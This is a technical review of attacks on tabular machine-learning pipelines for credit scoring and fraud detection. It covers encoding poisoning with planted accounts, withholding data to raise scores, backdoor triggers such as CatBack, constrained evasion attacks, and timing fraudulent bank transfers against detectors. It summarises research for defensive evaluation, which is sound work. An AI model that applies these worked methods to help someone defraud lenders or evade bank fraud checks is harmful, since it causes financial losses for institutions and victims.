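Target encoding replaces a category with its average outcome, here the default rate. Without smoothing, a category with a single record would get that record's own outcome as its code, and *Regularized target encoding outperforms traditional methods in supervised machine learning* (2021) explains that models then rely on the feature too heavily. Pipelines therefore usually pull small categories towards the overall mean:

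encoded value = (*n* × category mean + *m* × overall mean) / (*n* + *m*)

Here *n* is the number of records in the category and *m* is the smoothing strength, which works like *m* extra records with the average outcome.

| Occupation | Default rate | Encoded with *m* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 4% | 4.5% |
| Driver | 14% | 13.8% |
| Shopkeeper | 11% | 11.0% |
| Teacher | 6% | 6.7% |
| Florist (unseen) | none | 10.0% |

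Smoothing hardly affects these groups because each has at least 100 loans. It matters much more for a field such as the employer's name, where many values are rare. For an employer with five past applicants, none of whom defaulted, the encoded risk is (0 + 0.5)/10, or 5%, with *m* = 5. With *m* = 20, it is (0 + 2)/25, or 8%.

Now suppose a gang opens 20 accounts that list this employer, borrows small sums through them and repays the loans. We get the following results if we ignore the slight fall in the overall default rate.

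| Employer's record | *m* = 5 | *m* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No past applicants | 10% | 10% |
| 5 loans, all repaid | 5% | 8% |
| 25 loans, all repaid, 20 of them planted | 1.7% | 4.4% |

Once the lender recomputes its encodings, everyone who later names the employer gets the lower figure, which makes this a form of poisoning through retraining. For an employer with no defaults, halving the encoded risk takes another *n* + *m* repaid loans. With *n* = 5, that is 10 loans when *m* = 5 and 25 when *m* = 20, so stronger smoothing means the attacker needs more loans. A long record also makes the encoded risk harder to change. If an employer has 1,000 past applicants and 100 defaults, the same 20 planted accounts lower its encoded risk only from 10% to 9.8%.

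The default automatic setting in scikit-learn's *TargetEncoder* gives much less protection. It calculates a separate *m* for each category by dividing the variance of the outcome within the category by the overall variance. With an overall default rate of 10%, *m* cannot exceed 2.8. If a category has no defaults, its variance is zero, so *m* and the encoded risk are also zero. By this formula, a previously unknown employer gets an encoded risk of 0% after a single repaid loan. The library encodes the training data in separate parts to keep the model from relying too much on such values, but new applicants with that employer still get the 0%.

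*When is simple target encoding optimal?* (Hernández, 2026) instead fits one *m* to all categories together, so a short clean record still moves towards the mean. The study measured accuracy on 24 real features but did not test security. It found that a fixed *m* far from the fitted one can reduce accuracy, as the common default of 20 does on sparse advertising-click data. A lender that raises *m* to deter planted accounts may therefore predict honest applicants' repayment less accurately.

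Hernández estimates that between 17% and 42% of predictions on the click data and a set of book identifiers involve categories with at most one training record. The usual rule gives an unseen category the overall mean, but Hernández shows that the average outcome of categories seen exactly once is a better estimate when popularity and outcome are related. There were signs of such a relationship in 21 of the 23 real features tested. If employers with one past applicant had a default rate of 16%, an invented employer would get 16% instead of the overall mean of 10%, and many applicants would no longer gain by inventing one.

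### Hash encoding

A hash function turns any text into a number within a fixed range, so the pipeline doesn't need to keep a list of categories. *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning* (2009) used this method to fit personal spam filters for many users into limited memory. Here is a version with only three buckets.

| Occupation | Bucket | Default rate in the bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 1 | 12.3% |
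| Shopkeeper | 1 | 12.3% |
| Teacher | 2 | 6% |
| Accountant | 3 | 4% |
| Florist (unseen) | 3 | 4% |

Drivers and shopkeepers fall into the same bucket, so the model cannot tell them apart. The florist shares a bucket with the accountants and benefits from their record. *Multi-Probe Zero Collision Hash (MPZCH)* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, notes that a larger table makes these collisions less likely but cannot eliminate them as the number of distinct values grows. If 2,000 employer names fall at random into 1,000 buckets, a new name has an 86% chance of landing in an occupied one.

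An applicant who types a random name can't choose her bucket, but she may be able to try again. If one bucket in ten would get her approved, ten different names give her a 65% chance of landing in such a bucket at least once. Someone who knows the hash function can work out which bucket each name falls in without applying, unless the function depends on a secret key.

Accuracy tests may not reveal hash collisions, where two categories share the same code. In *Probabilistic Hash Embeddings for Online Learning of Categorical Features* (2025), predictions became less stable as collisions grew more likely, but worsened only slowly. The paper also combines several hash functions, which makes collisions rarer.

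*Tricking the Hashing Trick* (Cohen, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) proved that hashing is more generally vulnerable to repeated queries. The attacker submits ordinary inputs, observes the outputs, and then constructs one input whose hashed version is badly distorted. The number of queries needed grows with the square of a parameter that sets the size of the hashed vector. The result concerns long vectors, such as those representing the words of an email, so it applies less directly to a single field like occupation.

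### Free text and the "other" group

Many pipelines combine rare categories into one group. scikit-learn lets the designer set a minimum number of records or a maximum number of categories, and can send unseen values to the same group. Suppose the lender combines all occupations with fewer than 50 loans into "other", and this group has 100 loans and 8 defaults. A driver who types "mobility consultant", perhaps truthfully, then moves from a group with a 14% default rate to one with 8%.

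If 50 drivers do this and default at their usual rate, "other" will have 15 defaults among 150 loans, or 10%. Once the lender updates its figures, the drivers gain less, but genuine florists look riskier than they are.

The minimum loan count for a separate category creates an edge like those in binning. An occupation with 45 loans and no defaults is grouped into "other", which has an encoded risk of 8%. Five more repaid loans give the occupation its own category, and its encoded risk with *m* = 20 falls to 2.9%.

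Almeida suggests replacing easily exploited values with neutral ones, which have almost no effect on the model's output on average. For an invented occupation, the overall default rate is roughly neutral. Using it removes the chance of being grouped with accountants, but drivers who invent an occupation would still gain, because their own default rate is above average. A neutral value prevents gains only for people whose true value is neutral or better.

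Other encoders compare spellings. *Robustness of AutoML on Dirty Categorical Data* (2026) describes similarity encoding, which measures how closely a text resembles each known category. It gives "taxi drver" a code close to that of "taxi driver", so a deliberate typo achieves little. But an attacker can invent an employer whose name shares most of its letters with a respected bank's, and that name will get a code similar to the bank's.

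### Leaving a field blank

Pipelines often fill a missing number with the average and a missing category with the most common one. In the earlier deposit example, the applicant scored 0.77 with mean monthly deposits of 1,000, and each 1,000 added 0.10 to her score. If the average customer deposits 1,600 a month and she refuses the lender access to her bank account, the pipeline fills in 1,600. Her score rises to 0.83, and the lender approves the loan. Everyone with below-average deposits has the same reason to refuse access.

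Many pipelines add an indicator, a feature that is 1 if the value is missing and 0 otherwise. Suppose past customers with missing deposits repaid less often, so the model subtracts 0.08 for a blank. The applicant would now score 0.75 by hiding her deposits, so she is better off revealing them. However, in a linear formula the indicator has the same effect as filling in 800 instead of 1,600. An otherwise identical applicant with deposits of 400 would still gain by hiding them, scoring 0.75 instead of 0.71.

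scikit-learn treats missing categorical values as a separate category. With target encoding, a blank field gets the default rate of earlier applicants who left it blank, while an unseen value gets the overall mean. If the overall mean is 10% and those earlier applicants defaulted at 15%, an applicant who types nonsense would get an encoded risk of 10%, and one who leaves the field empty would get about 15%.

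Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, studied how to remove the incentive to hide values. They call a classifier truthful if hiding a value never improves the decision for the person who hides it. For example, applicants to US colleges may submit scores from either of two tests, the SAT and the ACT. A college that accepts applicants who submit only a high ACT score will also accept those who hid a low SAT score, because it cannot distinguish them from applicants who took only the ACT.

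One proposed solution is a modified logistic regression. It makes every feature zero or positive, counts a missing value as zero, and forbids negative weights, so omitting a value can never raise the score. If a high value is a bad sign, as with debt, the method can add a reversed copy of the feature or split it into intervals.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested this on credit-approval data from four countries. They balanced the classes so that guessing would be right half the time, and deleted 20% of the values at random to represent data missing for innocent reasons. They then simulated applicants who hid values whenever doing so improved their outcome. The table compares the truthful version of logistic regression with the ordinary one, which filled gaps with the mean or the most common value. Both used all features and split numeric values into intervals.

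| Data | Ordinary, nobody hides values | Ordinary, applicants hide values | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9% | 72.3% | 80.5% |
| Germany | 65.9% | 55.4% | 65.3% |
| Poland | 78.3% | 50.3% | 77.3% |
| Taiwan | 69.7% | 50.1% | 66.7% |

On the Polish and Taiwanese data, hiding values made the ordinary model about as accurate as a coin toss. When everyone was honest, the truthful version was between 0.4 and 3 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary model. The simulation is a severe test because it assumes applicants know the classifier and can hide any value without penalty.

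The damage from hiding values depends on what the pipeline fills in for them. On the Australian data, with four features and no intervals, hiding values lowered the ordinary model's accuracy only from 79.6% to 79.1%. Krishnaswamy and colleagues explain that the filled-in values there counted against the applicant. With a separate model for each combination of available features, accuracy fell much further, from 80.8% to 54.5%, because applicants could choose which model scored them.

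Truthful classifiers can harm people who have real gaps in their records, such as immigrants without a credit history. Krishnaswamy and colleagues consider this partly unavoidable, because if an applicant could get approved with no data, everyone could get approved by withholding all their data.

### Missing values as a hidden trigger

A missing-value indicator also gives an attacker another feature to control. *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor that uses these indicators. A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which planted training records make the model give a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears. The models in the study predicted deaths in hospital from 17 measurements over 48 hours. The pipeline filled gaps with the previous value or a standard one, and used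 a grid of indicators to record which values were real.

The trigger was a particular pattern of missing values. About 57% of the cells in such records are empty, so a few more or fewer may not look suspicious, and a second model generated patterns that resembled ordinary ones. With 0.4% of the training records poisoned, the attack succeeded 98% of the time against one of the four models, a linear one. A loan applicant can often choose which optional fields to leave blank, so she could produce such a trigger. But the attacker in the experiment also changed the outcomes recorded in the training data, which an applicant normally cannot do.

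### CatBack

Backdoor triggers for tables have mostly used numerical features, because an attacker can adjust them gradually. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, extended the method to categories by first turning them into real numbers. If a category occurs *c* times and the most common one occurs *c*max times, its number is

*r* = (*c*max − *c*) / (*c*max − 1)

In the example, categories A and B each occur 50 times, C 30 times and D 20 times. The method assigns 0 to both A and B, 0.408 to C and 0.612 to D, then adds 0.01 to B's value to break the tie. Each category now has its own number, so a lookup table can turn the numbers back into categories.

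The attacker trains a model on the converted data and searches for a single list of changes that can be added to almost any record to push its prediction towards a chosen class. The search penalises results far from the most common values and rounds each altered category to a valid one. The attacker then applies the changes to 1% to 10% of the training records, relabels those records as the chosen class, and converts the numbers back into categories. The victim receives a normal-looking table, encodes its categories as ordinary ordinal integers, and trains a model on it.

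Tajalli and colleagues tested four models (XGBoost, TabNet, FT-Transformer and SAINT) on five datasets covering census incomes, bank marketing, forest types, card fraud and particle physics. With 1% of the records poisoned, the trigger worked at least 94% of the time on the forest, fraud and physics data, and usually more than 99%. On the census and bank data it worked between 83% and 99% of the time, apart from one reported value of 10%, which is probably a misprint for 100%. Accuracy on clean records barely changed. Google's Vertex AI service, which builds models automatically, trained on data with 2% poisoned records without giving a warning, and the attack succeeded at least 97% of the time on all five datasets.

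In the main experiments, the attacker had the whole training set, including its labels. When the attacker had only 10% of the data, the success rate stayed above 99% on the three larger datasets but fell to 88–95% on the census data and 52–83% on the bank data.

The card-fraud and physics datasets contain no categories, so they cannot show whether the conversion helps. BadNets, an older attack that writes random valid values into some numerical features, already succeeded every time on the forest data. The conversion seems to matter most on the census and bank data. With 2% poisoning, CatBack succeeded 97% of the time against TabNet on the census data, compared with 53% for BadNets. But BadNets did slightly better against XGBoost on both datasets.

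*CatBack* therefore shows that a trigger spread over categories and numbers can survive conversion back to ordinary categories and a standard ordinal encoding. The attack experiments did not compare ordinal encoding with one-hot, target or hash encoding, so they do not show that it is weaker. Tajalli and colleagues compared their encoding with one-hot and ordinal encoding only for accuracy on clean data.

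A lender also can't infer from the results what an ordinary applicant could do, because borrowers cannot relabel past loans and the trigger can involve any column, including ones they do not control. In the experiments, the attacker applied the trigger directly to the test records, so nobody had to produce those values in a real application.

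## Experiments that edit the feature vector directly

In the *CatBack* experiments, the attacker wrote the trigger straight into finished test records. Most experiments on tabular models take the same shortcut of editing the feature vector directly. A researcher trains a model on a public dataset, picks test records and runs a program to look for a small change to each record's feature vector that flips the decision. The main result is the attack success rate, the share of records for which the program finds such a change.

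The search depends on how much access the program has to the model. With full access, it can compute the gradient, which measures how the model's error changes with each feature, and alter the record in the direction that increases the error. Without access to the model's internals, it can submit altered records and observe the scores or decisions. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies containing 61 attacks, of which 32 needed no knowledge of the model's internals and 23 assumed complete knowledge.

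Success rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 frauds, and an attack gets 45 of those 90 past it. The attack succeeds on 50% of the frauds the detector used to catch, but 55% of all frauds now go undetected. Some studies instead report robust accuracy, the share still classified correctly under attack, which is 45% here.

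### Three constraints on the edits

A program that can set every number freely will produce records that no customer could have. Researchers use three kinds of constraint to prevent this. The table shows how each applies to our loan applicant, whose monthly deposits average 1,000 and have never exceeded 1,100. It also shows how many of the reviewed studies enforce each constraint.

| Constraint | An edit it rules out | Studies, of 53 |
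|---|---|---|
| Which features may change | Raising the age of her oldest credit account from 14 months to 60 | 33 |
| Which values are valid | Making her 0.6 of a shopkeeper and 0.4 of a teacher | 38 |
| Which relations between features must hold | Raising her mean deposit to 1,300 while her largest stays at 1,100 | 28 |

Only 13 studies enforce all three. Restricting which features may change can alone determine the outcome, as Zeng and colleagues found on their payment data.

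Relations are the hardest to enforce because someone has to know them. In 14 studies the researchers wrote the rules by hand, and in five they extracted them from the data. Thirteen relied at least partly on methods such as generative models, which learn to produce realistic records and so should satisfy the relations implicitly. But Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a finding that up to 99% of the records from such models broke the rules.

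An applicant may be unable to produce a vector even if it satisfies all three constraints. A mean deposit of 1,300 with a maximum of 2,800 is consistent, and our applicant would produce it by depositing an extra 1,800 in the last month. Satisfying the constraints shows only that some customer could have these features, and this applicant may not have the extra 1,800.

Most studies measure effort as a distance between the old and new vectors, and 34 of the 53 build such a distance into the attack's objective. The practice comes from research on images, where a small distance means a person won't notice the change. In a table, changing "employed" to "unemployed" is a single edit, but the result describes a different applicant, whom the lender may be right to refuse. Only one study in the review measured success by the money the bank lost.

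### Replacing distance with cost

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that distance is the wrong limit on an attacker's changes. In their example, a fraudster may switch from an Android phone to an iPhone or raise a payment from $200 to $2,000. The fraudster cares what these changes cost and bring in, so it makes little sense to ask whether they are imperceptible.

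Their framework gives each edit a cost and each successful attack a gain. The utility of an attack is the difference:

utility = gain − cost

The adversary goes ahead only if the utility reaches a chosen margin. Suppose getting past the detector costs $250 in new equipment. The adversary would lose $50 on a $200 payment but make $1,750 on a $2,000 payment. An ordinary success rate would count both equally as successes.

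To find affordable attacks, Kireev and colleagues treat the possible feature vectors as nodes in a graph. An edge connects two vectors that differ in one feature, and its weight is the cost of that edit. At each step, the search chooses the edit that changes the model's score most per dollar. Keeping only the best candidate at each step gave results within a percentage point of keeping 10 or 100.

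They applied the framework to three datasets. To disguise Twitter bots, the adversary could buy older accounts, likes and retweets. In card payments, the adversary could change the card type, email domain and device type. In home-loan applications, the adversary could change 28 of the 33 features, including the time of the appointment, which is many more than the four the borrower controls in *FraudBench*.

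The researchers estimated the costs. They point out that a defender doesn't need exact figures, because a model that withstands an adversary with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. This holds only if the estimates are no higher than the true costs, and the researchers may have overlooked an easy way to change a feature that looks hard to change.

The framework also assumes that the costs of separate edits add up, and the experiments avoided features that depend on each other. Aggregate features break this assumption. Our applicant's deposit of 1,800 raises the mean, the maximum and the standard deviation, so adding a separate cost for each would count the same deposit three times.

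### How hard the program searches

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) kept a distance limit but enforced all three kinds of constraint. The attack first runs a fast gradient search that penalises constraint violations and, after every step, recalculates any feature computed from others. If this search fails, the attack runs a slower genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates a population of altered records and keeps the best. A record that flips the decision but violates a constraint counts as a failure.

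The attacks targeted five kinds of neural network on four datasets, using only records from the class an adversary would want to escape, such as rejected loans or botnet traffic. The table gives the percentage of these records that each network classified correctly before and after the attack.

| Network | Loans, before | Loans, after | Botnets, before | Botnets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
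| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 97.8 | 94.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 95.1 | 40.8 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 96.1 | 0.0 |

On the other two datasets, accuracy fell from 93–94% to 9–58% for phishing addresses, and from 72–80% to 5–64% for deaths in intensive care.

The botnet data have 360 rules relating features, by far the most of the four datasets. Under these rules, the gradient search found no valid changes, but the genetic algorithm found them for every botnet record that TabNet had classified correctly. TabTransformer and STG lost no accuracy under the same rules, so the difference in robustness comes from the networks.

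The models' apparent resistance may also depend on how thoroughly the attack searches. When Simonetto and colleagues gave the genetic algorithm more iterations, RLN's accuracy on botnets fell from 94.0% to zero, though TabTransformer and STG still resisted the attack. On the loan data, an older gradient attack changed none of RLN's decisions and left its accuracy at 68.3%, but the new gradient search reduced it to 0.2% under the same rules.

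When an experiment succeeds in changing a model's decision by editing the feature vector directly, it proves that two similar, apparently valid vectors get opposite decisions. It does not show whether an adversary could cause the change, because the program never had to find a deposit, a browser session or a packet that would produce the second vector.

When a search finds no edit that works, an attack through the raw data may still be possible. A genetic algorithm checks only a sample of the permitted edits, and a distance limit excludes large edits that may be easy to make, such as adding a zero to a stated income. A failed search would prove that no such attack could work if it had checked every vector the adversary can produce.

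### Learning the rules from the data

Writing hundreds of rules by hand is slow and requires knowledge of each field. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) extracts them automatically, using a method from database research that finds denial constraints. A denial constraint lists conditions that must not all be true at once. For our lender, one might forbid a record with no earlier loans but one repaid loan.

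CaFA works in three stages. First, it collects constraints that at most 1% of the pairs of training records violate. It then runs a gradient attack adapted to tables, which takes steps in proportion to each feature's range, rounds whole numbers and keeps exactly one active category. It can optionally repeat the attack, freezing the least useful feature each time so that fewer features change. Finally, a logic solver adjusts the altered record to satisfy the constraints, if the limits on the edits allow it.

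The researchers tested it on phishing pages, a bank's marketing calls and census records. The table below gives results for an ordinary neural network with five hidden layers. In each cell, the first figure is the share of records misclassified after the attack, and the second is the share that were both misclassified and satisfied the learned constraints.

| Data | Ordinary gradient attack | CaFA without learned constraints | Full CaFA |
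|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 100% / 0.3% | 94.0% / 47.4% | 63.5% / 58.5% |
| Bank | 100% / 4.9% | 78.1% / 16.0% | 44.7% / 27.3% |
| Census | 100% / 3.5% | 87.5% / 20.4% | 65.2% / 32.4% |

The ordinary attack, which could make far larger edits, fooled the network every time, but almost never with a record that satisfied the constraints. Full CaFA fooled the network less often but produced more successful records that satisfied them. The published formula divides by all test records, and the network already misclassified 11% of the bank records before any attack, so a few of the successes may not be due to the edits. Against TabNet, full CaFA reached 44.1% on the phishing data, 17.6% on the bank data and 43.7% on the census data.

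Ben-Tov and colleagues measure how much an attack changes the input by the number of features changed and by the largest numerical change as a fraction of that feature's range. Valid, successful attacks on the ordinary network changed three or four features on average, and the largest change averaged between 1% and 2% of the range. The limit was 1/30 of the range, or about 3.3%. A single extreme value in the data would widen the range and so loosen any limit based on it.

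Switching a category adds one to the number of features changed and nothing to the second measure, so choosing another occupation counts the same as altering a category in a bureau file. CaFA enforces valid values and relations but does not restrict which features the adversary controls. Two of its three datasets also lack an obvious adversary, since few people would gain from distorting a forecast of who will buy a bank's product.

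The learned constraints are also imperfect. On the bank data, the chosen set of 5,000 constraints caught 75.1% of the records the researchers deliberately made impossible, but it also rejected 11.7% of genuine test records. A set of 3.5 million caught every impossible record but rejected 85.6% of genuine ones, while a set of 100 accepted nearly all genuine records but caught only 7.1% of impossible ones.

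CaFA succeeded on about 78% of the bank records with a weak set of constraints, and on about 30% with a set close to the chosen one. A lender that reads only the success rate can't tell whether a low figure comes from a strong model or strict constraints. When the researchers rebuilt 11 real phishing pages by hand to match CaFA's edits, up to about 55% evaded the detector. In that test, using the learned constraints did no better than changing as few features as possible.

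### Discounting implausible records

A test can give implausible records less weight instead of rejecting them. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) does this with AURORA, an open-source testing tool. AURORA measures the distance between the original and altered records, scaling numerical features and counting changed positions in one-hot codes. A successful attack keeps its full weight up to a threshold distance. Beyond that, the weight falls steadily to 10% at twice the threshold, then approaches zero.

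One experiment tested a CatBoost model, which consists of decision trees, on 1,000 records from GeNIS, a network intrusion detection dataset. Its four features were the bytes sent, the longest gap between the sender's packets, the protocol and the connection state. The model classified 99.3% of the unaltered records correctly.

Two of the attacks, HopSkipJump and BoundaryAttack, came from image research. AURORA ran them in their original form and in an adapted form that, at the end, rounded integer features to whole numbers and kept one category active. It also ran A2PM, an attack that stays within the intervals and combinations of categories found in the data. The results below are for attacks that only had to change the prediction to any other class.

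| Attack | Predictions changed | After the discount |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, original | 81.8% | 0.12% |
| HopSkipJump, adapted | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| BoundaryAttack, original | 68.8% | 0.1% |
| BoundaryAttack, adapted | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| A2PM | 89.2% | 89.2% |

The discount is justified, because the original HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 into columns that should contain only 0 or 1. But it can make a fragile model look robust if the test doesn't include suitable attacks. AURORA combines its measurements into a robustness score from 0 to 100. Based on the strongest attack for each goal, the model scored 73 when AURORA ran only the original image attacks and 13 when it ran the adapted attacks and A2PM.

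The discount is also quite lenient on changes to categorical features. Silva and colleagues set the threshold by adding two for each categorical feature to the typical sizes of the numerical features. Switching one category changes two positions in its one-hot code, so with two categorical features an attack can switch both without penalty. The adapted HopSkipJump had a typical distance of 4.0, which is what two switches would produce.

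AURORA also doesn't check relations between features, which its developers mention as future work. For example, a flow labelled as UDP but ending in a TCP reset is impossible because UDP has no resets, but it would pass the checks on individual features. The tool's standard constraints also don't account for who controls a feature. An attacker can't always set the state of a connection, for instance, because it depends partly on the victim's replies.

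### When a valid vector looks invalid

AURORA treats a one-hot group with no active value as invalid. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that such a group can occur when the input omits a feature, but the tool can't distinguish that case from a fault. Some pipelines also legitimately produce an all-zero group for an unseen occupation, such as our florist.

Under AURORA's formula, the penalty for an invalid category applies only when the record has already passed the distance threshold. Setting the "shopkeeper" column to zero changes one position, which is below the threshold, so a record with only this edit would keep its full weight.

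Tests with stricter validity rules would miss this manipulation. CaFA, for example, requires exactly one active value in each one-hot group, so its search cannot find the all-zero record that can get our applicant her loan when she types "florist". Researchers therefore need to base their definition of a valid value on the pipeline's actual settings, because a general rule about one-hot codes can exclude one of the easiest manipulations.

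### Could a real payment look like this?

The card-fraud experiment in *Foe for Fraud* uses none of the three constraints. Its dataset contains 284,807 European card payments from two days in 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. The attack is the fast gradient sign method, which moves every feature by the same amount in whichever direction makes the model more likely to err. With steps of 2.2, the share of frauds that a logistic regression caught fell from 92% to 56%.

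In the earlier example, the step of 2.2 applies to all 28 principal components and to the amount. The amount falls by 11%, from 19.73 to 17.53, and the paper describes it as nearly unchanged.

To find out whether any payment could have these features, the bank would have to reverse the calculation that produced the components and inspect the original fields. Each field would shift by a weighted sum of 28 steps of plus or minus 2.2. Any count would still have to be a whole number, and any category code would have to match a real category. It is very unlikely that every field would meet such conditions. Outsiders can't check, because the dataset's publishers kept the original fields confidential.

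Another reason to doubt this example is that a shift of 2.2 in every component is a much greater departure from normal for V28 than for V1. Principal components usually come in order of decreasing spread, so the last ones vary much less between payments than the first. A limit scaled to each component's spread would probably have ruled out the example.

However, any real payment on the approved side of the threshold would work for the thief, even if it doesn't produce this exact vector. The experiment doesn't rule out such a payment. To look for one, the bank could vary the fields a thief can set, such as the amount and the merchant, and run each variation through its own pipeline.

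The experiment may also understate the model's weakness. Larger steps did not reduce the detection rate below 56%. Rounding is a likelier explanation for this than a limit on the attack's effectiveness, which *Foe for Fraud* suggests. In logistic regression, each increase in the step should lower the fraud score further, until every fraud goes undetected. But when the predicted probability of fraud is so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1, the calculated gradient is zero and the attack leaves that record unchanged.

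A random forest, a model made of many decision trees, also classified 34 of the 36 successful records as legitimate. The paper interprets this as evidence that attacks transfer between different kinds of model. That may be right, but the experiment did not compare these edits with random shifts of the same size. Frauds make up only 0.17% of the data, so a large shift in almost any direction may place a record among legitimate payments.

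## Experiments that change the raw records

The card-fraud example left open whether a real payment could have the features used in the successful attack. Experiments that change raw records avoid this problem because the pipeline computes the features from an altered payment, network packet or file. They are harder to set up because each application area needs its own experiment. Ben-Tov and colleagues knew of no technique that produces problem-space attacks, which alter the raw records, across application areas, and note that researchers keep building new ones even for closely related areas.

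### From a feature vector back to a record

Suppose our loan applicant uses a feature-space attack and finds that she needs a mean monthly deposit of 1,300. She can't run the pipeline backwards to get the individual deposits, because many deposit histories have this mean and some feature vectors match no history. Researchers call this the inverse mapping problem.

An attacker can't always produce a given feature vector, even an ordinary one. Many customers receive five payments in a month, but an attacker who has already received six can't go back to five. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar constraint in bank fraud, where aggregate features depend on an account's past use, which limits what a thief can do with the account.

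There are two main ways to search for a suitable record. The first starts from the desired feature vector and follows the gradient of the model's score to find edits that bring the record closer to it. This requires at least an approximate way to map features back to records. The second tries various edits to the record and keeps the ones that improve the score. It only needs to run the pipeline forwards, so it suits counts, categories and time windows, where a small edit often changes nothing and the gradient gives no guidance.

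### Side effects and the score

Editing a real record also changes some features the adversary didn't intend to change, called side-effect features. If δ is the intended change to the feature vector and η is the change from side effects, the decision depends on *f*(*g*(*z*) + δ + η).

The table compares editing the applicant's mean deposit directly with two ways of producing the same mean in her account. The scores use the earlier formula, which adds 0.10 for every 1,000 in the mean deposit and subtracts 0.05 for every 1,000 in the standard deviation.

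| | Before | Mean edited directly | 1,800 added last month | 600 added in each of three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Maximum | 1,100 | 1,100 | 2,800 | 1,700 |
| Standard deviation | 58 | 58 | 673 | 337 |
| Score | 0.770 | 0.800 | 0.769 | 0.786 |

The direct edit reaches the 0.80 threshold, so it would count as a success in a feature-space experiment. Both sets of real deposits produce the right mean, but neither gets her the loan.

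Side effects can also help the adversary. If a high maximum improved the model's score for the adversary, the single large deposit would help more than the direct edit. But if the feature-space attack is already the strongest one its constraints allow, the real version can at best equal it. When a feature-space attack only just crosses the threshold, nobody can tell in advance whether the real version will cross it too. An attack that crosses by a wide margin can withstand larger unhelpful side effects.

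The size of the effect varies between pipelines. In preliminary experiments with Android malware, *PAD* (2023) found that side-effect features did not notably reduce attack success.

### What makes an attack realistic

The table lists Pierazzi and colleagues' four conditions from the loan example, with a way to check each one. The last column applies the conditions to a thief who makes transfers from someone else's bank account.

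| Condition | How to check it | For a fraudulent transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Available changes | List the edits the adversary can make | The thief can add transfers but not delete earlier ones |
| Preserved function | Run automated tests on the altered object | The money must reach an account the thief can use |
| Plausibility | Usually ask people to judge, since this is hard to automate | An analyst who sees the transfer must find it normal |
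| Survival of preprocessing | Run the cleaning steps and see whether they remove the change | The transfer must pass any filters that run before the model |

Even studies that alter real objects often skip some of these checks. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises studies of problem-space attacks on network detectors for not testing whether the altered traffic still does harm.

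Lunghi and colleagues argue that a card thief's payments don't need to look plausible to a human, because investigators look at only a few of the most suspicious ones. That seems right for card payments, but plausibility matters more when a lender's staff read every large application.

The list of available changes can also determine the result of an experiment. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a study of malware detection, separates this list from the strategy for choosing among the changes. If a new attack uses both a longer list and a new strategy, a higher success rate doesn't show which one caused the improvement.

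### Fraudulent transfers at a bank

In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), Carminati, Santini and colleagues tested an attack that works through raw transfers. Their two anonymised datasets came from one banking group. The first contains 548,833 transactions by 53,243 customers from January 2012 to August 2013, and the second contains 470,801 transactions by 58,481 customers from October 2014 to February 2015. The bank had removed known frauds, so the researchers worked with its experts to add synthetic ones, which made up about 1% of transactions.

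For each new transfer, the pipeline looks up the customer's earlier ones and computes counts, totals, means and standard deviations over windows from an hour to 30 days. It also computes some of these for transfers to the same recipient, to the same country or from the same internet address. Other features record whether the recipient is new and how far the amount is from the customer's average.

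The thief in the experiment has access to the victim's account and controls only two raw inputs, the amount and the time of each transfer. Time matters because old transfers drop out of the windows. Suppose a customer paid 900 in rent on 1 March and sent 60 to a friend on 20 March. A fraudulent transfer of 2,500 on 30 March brings the 30-day total to 3,460. If the thief waits until 2 April, the rent has left the window and the same transfer brings the total to 2,560.

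The attacker chooses the times using a fraud detector they have trained themselves, which Carminati and colleagues call an oracle. The attacker combines each candidate transfer with the victim's history, computes the features and runs the oracle on them. The attacker then makes only the transfers that the oracle classifies as legitimate. The bank's detector processes these transfers and flags the most suspicious 1% of all transactions.

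The researchers compared three strategies: 20 transfers of €2,500 per victim, 10 of €10,000, or 5 of €15,000. They also gave the attacker four levels of knowledge:

- Black-box: the attacker knows nothing about the detector, but has the older dataset and a month of the victim's transactions.
- Black-box with data: the attacker has the detector's own training data, but doesn't know how the bank computes its features.
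- Grey-box: the attacker knows how the bank computes its features, but has only the older dataset and the victim's month of transactions.
- White-box: the attacker knows everything and can use an exact copy of the detector as the oracle.

The next table gives the evasion rate, which is the share of the attacker's transfers that the bank's detector let through, averaged over the three strategies. For comparison, the first column of figures shows how many ordinary synthetic frauds each detector missed in a validation test.

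| Detector | Missed without the attack | Black-box | Black-box with data | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4% | 62% | 58% | 61% | 100% |
| Active learning | 10% | 70% | 63% | 77% | 100% |
| XGBoost | 6% | 84% | 79% | 83% | 100% |
| Neural network | 13% | 87% | 88% | 89% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Banksealer | 89% | 84% | 84% | Not tested | 100% |

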